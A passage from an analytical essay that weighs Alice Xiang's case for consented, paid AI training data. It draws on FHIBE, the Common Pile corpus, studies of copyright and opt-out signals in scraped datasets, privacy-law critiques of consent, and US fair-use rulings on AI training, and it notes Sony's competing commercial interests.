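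A test dataset built with consent also can't show who is missing from a model's training data. Researchers have to examine the training data itself for that, usually without self-reported labels. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) sampled 79,902 images from the dataset and estimated the age, gender and race of each detected face.

AI Magazine presents FHIBE as a better alternative to scraping, and Sony AI's project page, *What is FHIBE?*, urges the whole industry to build AI on ethical data. FHIBE supports that ambition well for evaluation, because it shows that a company can get meaningful consent from nearly 2,000 people, pay them and produce a test that finds real faults. The Nature paper is more cautious than the publicity about training. Its authors hope others can cut costs by starting from their procedures, but they write that collecting data ethically at the scale training requires needs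 further research.

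## Generative AI: consent, payment and creators' rights

In May 2026, six months after FHIBE came out, Xiang turned from test images to the data behind chatbots and image generators. Her TIME op-ed, *Are We Entering the Age of Data Nihilism?*, makes an argument in five steps:

1. Since OpenAI showed what huge datasets could do, AI companies have competed for data.
2. To win, they collect it with little regard for the people who created it, and regulators in the US, Japan and India have tacitly accepted this.
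3. People feel powerless to stop it and come to believe that their data has lost its value. Xiang calls this belief data nihilism.
4. The money goes to the few companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators.
5. Developers could get data with consent and fair pay instead, so the choice between data rights and progress is a "false dichotomy".

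Xiang concludes that researchers and regulators should work out how people can control AI developers' use of their data and get paid for it. The first two steps of her argument describe recent history fairly well, though she expects quality to matter more than quantity as developers run out of new data. She doesn't give enough support for the other three.

### Do people think their data is worthless?

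For the third step, Xiang cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 81% of Americans were concerned about how companies use their data and 73% believed they had little or no control over it. The survey is good evidence that people feel powerless but poor evidence of nihilism, because people who thought their data was worthless would have little reason to worry about it.

Some people are also fighting back. Xiang mentions dozens of lawsuits by authors, artists and musicians. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), a paper about training models on openly licensed text, cites a sharp rise in mid-2023 in the number of websites that block AI crawlers. Someone who only posts holiday photos has no lawyer and no website to block crawlers from, so resignation may be more common among ordinary users, though the two survey figures don't show that. If people still care and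 only lack a way to object, giving them one that works might be enough.

### Who loses money

Xiang calls the result "one of the greatest wealth transfers in modern history" but doesn't estimate its size. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote a language model's training text would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages. But that unpaid work was spread across many people. If AI companies paid $10 billion a year and five billion internet users shared it equally, each would get $2 a year. A payment that small wouldn't make most people feel that their data was valuable.

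The word "transfer" also fits some cases better than others. Copying a holiday photo doesn't take it away from its owner, who may get some use out of a free chatbot in return, but an illustrator can lose commissions to an image generator trained on her drawings. In *Consent and Compensation*, the law professors Pasquale and Sun worry mainly about losses like the illustrator's, where AI companies use creators' work without paying and then compete with them.

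A fee for training might not be what the illustrator needs most, because it wouldn't bring back clients who have switched to a generator. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 artists, writers and programmers, and found that consent, credit and compensation protect creative workers less straightforwardly than the public debate suggests. They argue that copyright is mainly a legal tool for these workers, whose real concern is their careers. They also cite research showing that creative workers will give up some pay to get credit for their work, which Xiang's op-ed doesn't discuss.

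### How good a model can openly licensed text produce?

IEEE Spectrum asked Xiang about "creator-centric" generative AI and whether Sony could help build it. Xiang thinks such problems begin with the data, which implies that a generator that treats artists fairly has to start with work they agreed to supply.

In the op-ed, Xiang offers FHIBE as evidence that this is possible, but it is a test set and far too small to train such a model. She was more cautious with AIhub, hoping that some researchers would learn to train good models on less data while others learned to collect more data ethically, until the two could "meet in the middle". She told AI Magazine that companies have been slow to follow Sony because of the cost and because data collected with consent has less visual variety. She calls the second problem a "perceived trade-off" that investment can solve, but her own team measured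 a gap in variety, so the trade-off is real for now.

Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile, a collection of eight terabytes of text that is either in the public domain or licensed for anyone to use for any purpose. It came from 30 sources, including scientific papers, old books, court decisions, computer code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. The team then trained two language models with seven billion parameters each, one on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and the other on two trillion.

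The first model beat older models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks. It did well on factual knowledge and very well on code, but it was weaker on some tests of everyday common sense. The team suggests this may be because the Common Pile has little text from personal blogs or about hobbies and sports.

Those older models came out in 2023 and 2024. The team also included Qwen3 8B in the comparison, a 2025 model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens. It did better on most benchmarks. Kandpal and colleagues point out that this comparison isn't fair, because Qwen3 was trained on 18 to 36 times as many tokens. But a developer limited to open licences would struggle to match that amount. To reach even two trillion tokens, the team had to reuse its text, some of it up to 16 times.

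The datasets differed in more than quantity. In a separate experiment, the team trained several small models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different dataset. The model trained on FineWeb, a filtered collection of ordinary web pages, scored highest on most benchmarks, but the Common Pile model scored highest on those that tested scientific and scholarly knowledge.

So a developer can build a useful language model without unlicensed text, but the Common Pile doesn't show that anyone could build a leading one that way. Avoiding unlicensed data looks harder for image generators. Kandpal and colleagues mention CommonCanvas, a collection of about 70 million Creative Commons images for training them, which is around 1% of the size of LAION-5B.

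### Why an open licence isn't consent

Even the Common Pile falls short of informed consent, because an open licence gives everyone permission in advance, for any purpose. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose these licences may not have been thinking of AI training, although most of the licences cover future media and formats. Someone who put a Creative Commons licence on a blog in 2010 couldn't have known how its posts would be used in a chatbot.

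The licences don't provide payment either, since they let people use the work for free. Many require credit, but researchers still can't reliably trace a model's answer to the texts that influenced it. Some licences are also false, because people repost other people's work under terms they have no right to offer. The team left out several sources for this reason and admits that it may have missed some cases.

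The team got some of its text by searching 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, the web archive behind LAION-5B, for pages with a Creative Commons mark. This respects copyright much better than the usual kind of scraping, but it is still scraping, and nobody asked the writers for permission.

### How refusals get lost

People already signal their objections to AI training in several ways, but developers often miss or ignore these signals. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* looked for them in CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs drawn from Common Crawl. The researchers used two English-language samples, the larger with about 48 million downloadable images.

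The researchers searched the captions, the text inside the pictures and the hidden data in each file for copyright notices. They found notices for 2.55% of the larger sample, which would mean about 122 million images in the full dataset. Checking only the captions would have found 8% of these. They also examined 955 images by eye and saw watermarks on 106. The most accurate of the four detection methods they tried missed about 40% of the watermarked images, and about half of the images it flagged had no watermark.

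Among CommonPool images from the 50 most common web domains, 60% came from sites whose terms of service prohibit scraping. Many sites also use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers what to avoid. Of the files that mentioned OpenAI's crawler, 93%, weighted by number of images, banned it from the whole site. But as with LAION-5B, people who train on CommonPool download the images themselves. Their software doesn't normally identify itself as an AI crawler, so a ban on named crawlers doesn't stop it.

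These numbers don't measure refusals exactly. A copyright notice shows that someone claims a picture, not that they object to AI training. A website may ban scraping to protect its own business, whatever its users want. But a picture without a notice may belong to someone who would refuse if they knew about the dataset.

### Opt-in or opt-out?

*How Do Data Owners Say No?* recommends an opt-in system, in which developers need permission before using people's data, partly because many people don't know about scraping. *Training AI on User-Generated Content* proposes that US states use consumer protection law to require such permission for material such as TikTok videos and family photos on Instagram.

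Xiang asks for "opt-in or opt-out schemes" without choosing between them. The choice matters because people tend to leave defaults alone, so developers could keep using nearly everything under an opt-out rule but almost nothing under an opt-in rule until they had asked. The paper Xiang co-wrote called FFHQ's opt-out "hollow", and by that standard an opt-out isn't consent.

An opt-in rule could also fail by giving people one more box to tick without reading. Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, thinks privacy law already relies too much on such boxes. Cofone (2025) argues in *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 1* that online agreements at scale aren't meaningful consent, though he doesn't dismiss consent in general.

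In *Is Our Privacy Law Ready for the Age of AI?* (2026), a podcast interview from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Cofone gives two main reasons not to rely on consent to protect privacy. The first is that nobody could read every privacy policy, and reading one reveals little about the risks. "We share data with third parties" might mean that a company rents secure storage or that it sells your details to data brokers. The second is that one person's data can reveal things about others. When hackers broke into the DNA-testing company 23andMe, they also learned about customers' relatives, who had never agreed to anything. Cofone would worry less about how companies collect data and more about what they do with it, and would make companies liable if they profit from using people's information against those people.

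The first reason counts strongly against a tick box in an app with a billion users, but only weakly against FHIBE, whose participants learned about specific risks and signed a form for a specific project. The second reason applies to both, as the study of Uyghur faces illustrated.

Liability for harm would suit someone whose face ends up in a surveillance system, but it would do little for a novelist, because a company that trains on her book isn't using personal information against her. She objects that the company took her work without asking or paying. So Cofone's argument is a good reason not to rely on mass consent for privacy, but it doesn't apply to most of Xiang's case for creators.

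### Paying without asking

Pasquale and Sun propose a compromise for copyrighted work. Owners who object could document an infringement and then require the AI company to remove their work from its databases. AI companies would pay a levy for everyone else's unlicensed work, and a central authority would distribute the money to the copyright owners. The rules could apply first to the largest companies.

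The levy is the better half of the plan. A company wouldn't have to find and negotiate with millions of people before training, and creators could receive money without hiring a lawyer. The authority would still have to find out what each model was trained on and decide how much a poem is worth compared with a software manual.

The opt-out is weaker because writers can't easily document an infringement when companies keep their training data secret, and removing a work, like deleting a photograph, doesn't change models already trained on it. The scheme also wouldn't help the woman photographed at the street market, because she doesn't own the photo's copyright.

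### The case for scraping

The technology industry's main answer is that developers don't need permission. The US doctrine of fair use allows some uses of copyrighted work without it. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied and the effect on its market. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, defends training as fair use. AI companies argue that training turns the works into something new.

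Restricting scraping could have practical drawbacks beyond the cost of consent and the advantage to companies that already hold a lot of data. *The Great Scrape*, which is mostly critical of scraping, acknowledges that it makes web search, archives and valuable research possible. A ban on all scraping would harm these uses, though Xiang objects only to scraping for AI.

Governments also worry that if they require consent, developers in other countries will overtake theirs. Xiang replies that ethically sourced data needn't hold back innovation, but this assumes that developers can match their rivals without unlicensed data, and the Common Pile results don't show that they can. A levy addresses the worry better because, although it raises developers' costs, it leaves them most of the data.

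### Where US courts stand

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in lawsuits against companies that had trained language models on books. According to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025), Judge William Alsup decided in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that the training was fair use but that building a library of pirated books wasn't. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the other judge ruled for Meta, largely because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that both decisions depended on the facts of each case. A month earlier, the US Copyright Office had concluded that some training may be fair use and some may not.

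Anthropic settled the *Bartz* case for $1.5 billion. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, calls the settlement a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. That's misleading, because the court had ruled for Anthropic on the training and against it on the pirated library.

On 29 September 2026 a US appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defence. Ross had allegedly used thousands of legal summaries from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train a competing search engine for court opinions, which didn't generate new content. The court stressed that this wasn't a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content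 Fight*, but lawyers expect other cases to test its reasoning soon.

Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Mills interprets the *Thomson Reuters* decision as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. If other courts accept this interpretation, each licence that one AI company buys will make it harder for the others to claim they don't need one.

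According to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026), the question was still open on 5 November 2026. CCIA considers a group of cases against OpenAI the most important chance yet to resolve it. If AI companies win, creators will lose much of their bargaining power, because few companies will pay for work they can legally use for free. Such a ruling would not invalidate Xiang's ethical argument or the privacy claims of people in photographs.

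### Sony's interest

Sony has interests on both sides. About half its business is in content creation, according to IEEE Spectrum, and Sony Music was one of the record companies that sued the AI music generators Suno and Udio in 2024. If developers had to ask permission to use training data and pay for it, Sony could earn licence fees from its music, films and games.

Sony also uses AI. Two days after Xiang's op-ed appeared, the company presented its AI strategy on an earnings call, and The Stack highlights Sony's interest in fine-tuned models and proprietary data. Wccftech's *Sony Becomes Biggest Publisher to Openly Embrace AI in Game Development* reports that Sony Pictures has invested more than $50 million in AI and that Sony is exploring generative AI for video production with the games company Bandai Namco. PlayStation's studios use AI for testing, programming and animation, according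 to 80 Level. One tool, Mockingbird, reportedly takes a fraction of a second to do facial animation work that used to take hours.

Stricter rules would probably hurt Sony less than most other AI users, because Sony can adapt models with material it already owns. Sony might still pay more, though, because fine-tuning starts from an existing model, and that model's developer might raise its price if it had to pay for data.

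This is a reason to check Xiang's claims against evidence that doesn't come from Sony, though it doesn't make her argument wrong. Her position on photographs of people is hard to explain by self-interest, since asking everyone for consent would make Sony's computer vision products more expensive to develop.

Xiang's position on creative work largely matches Sony's interest. The term "data rights holder" can hide a conflict between companies and creators because it covers both a singer and the label that owns her recordings. If an AI company pays to train on her album, the label may collect the fee, and her share will depend on her contract. The label might even be able to license the album against her wishes. Pasquale and Sun's levy has a similar problem because it pays copyright owners, and the two acknowledge that many creators have signed their copyrights away. Xiang doesn't explain in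 the op-ed how creators would get a say, or a fair share of the money, when a company like Sony owns the rights.
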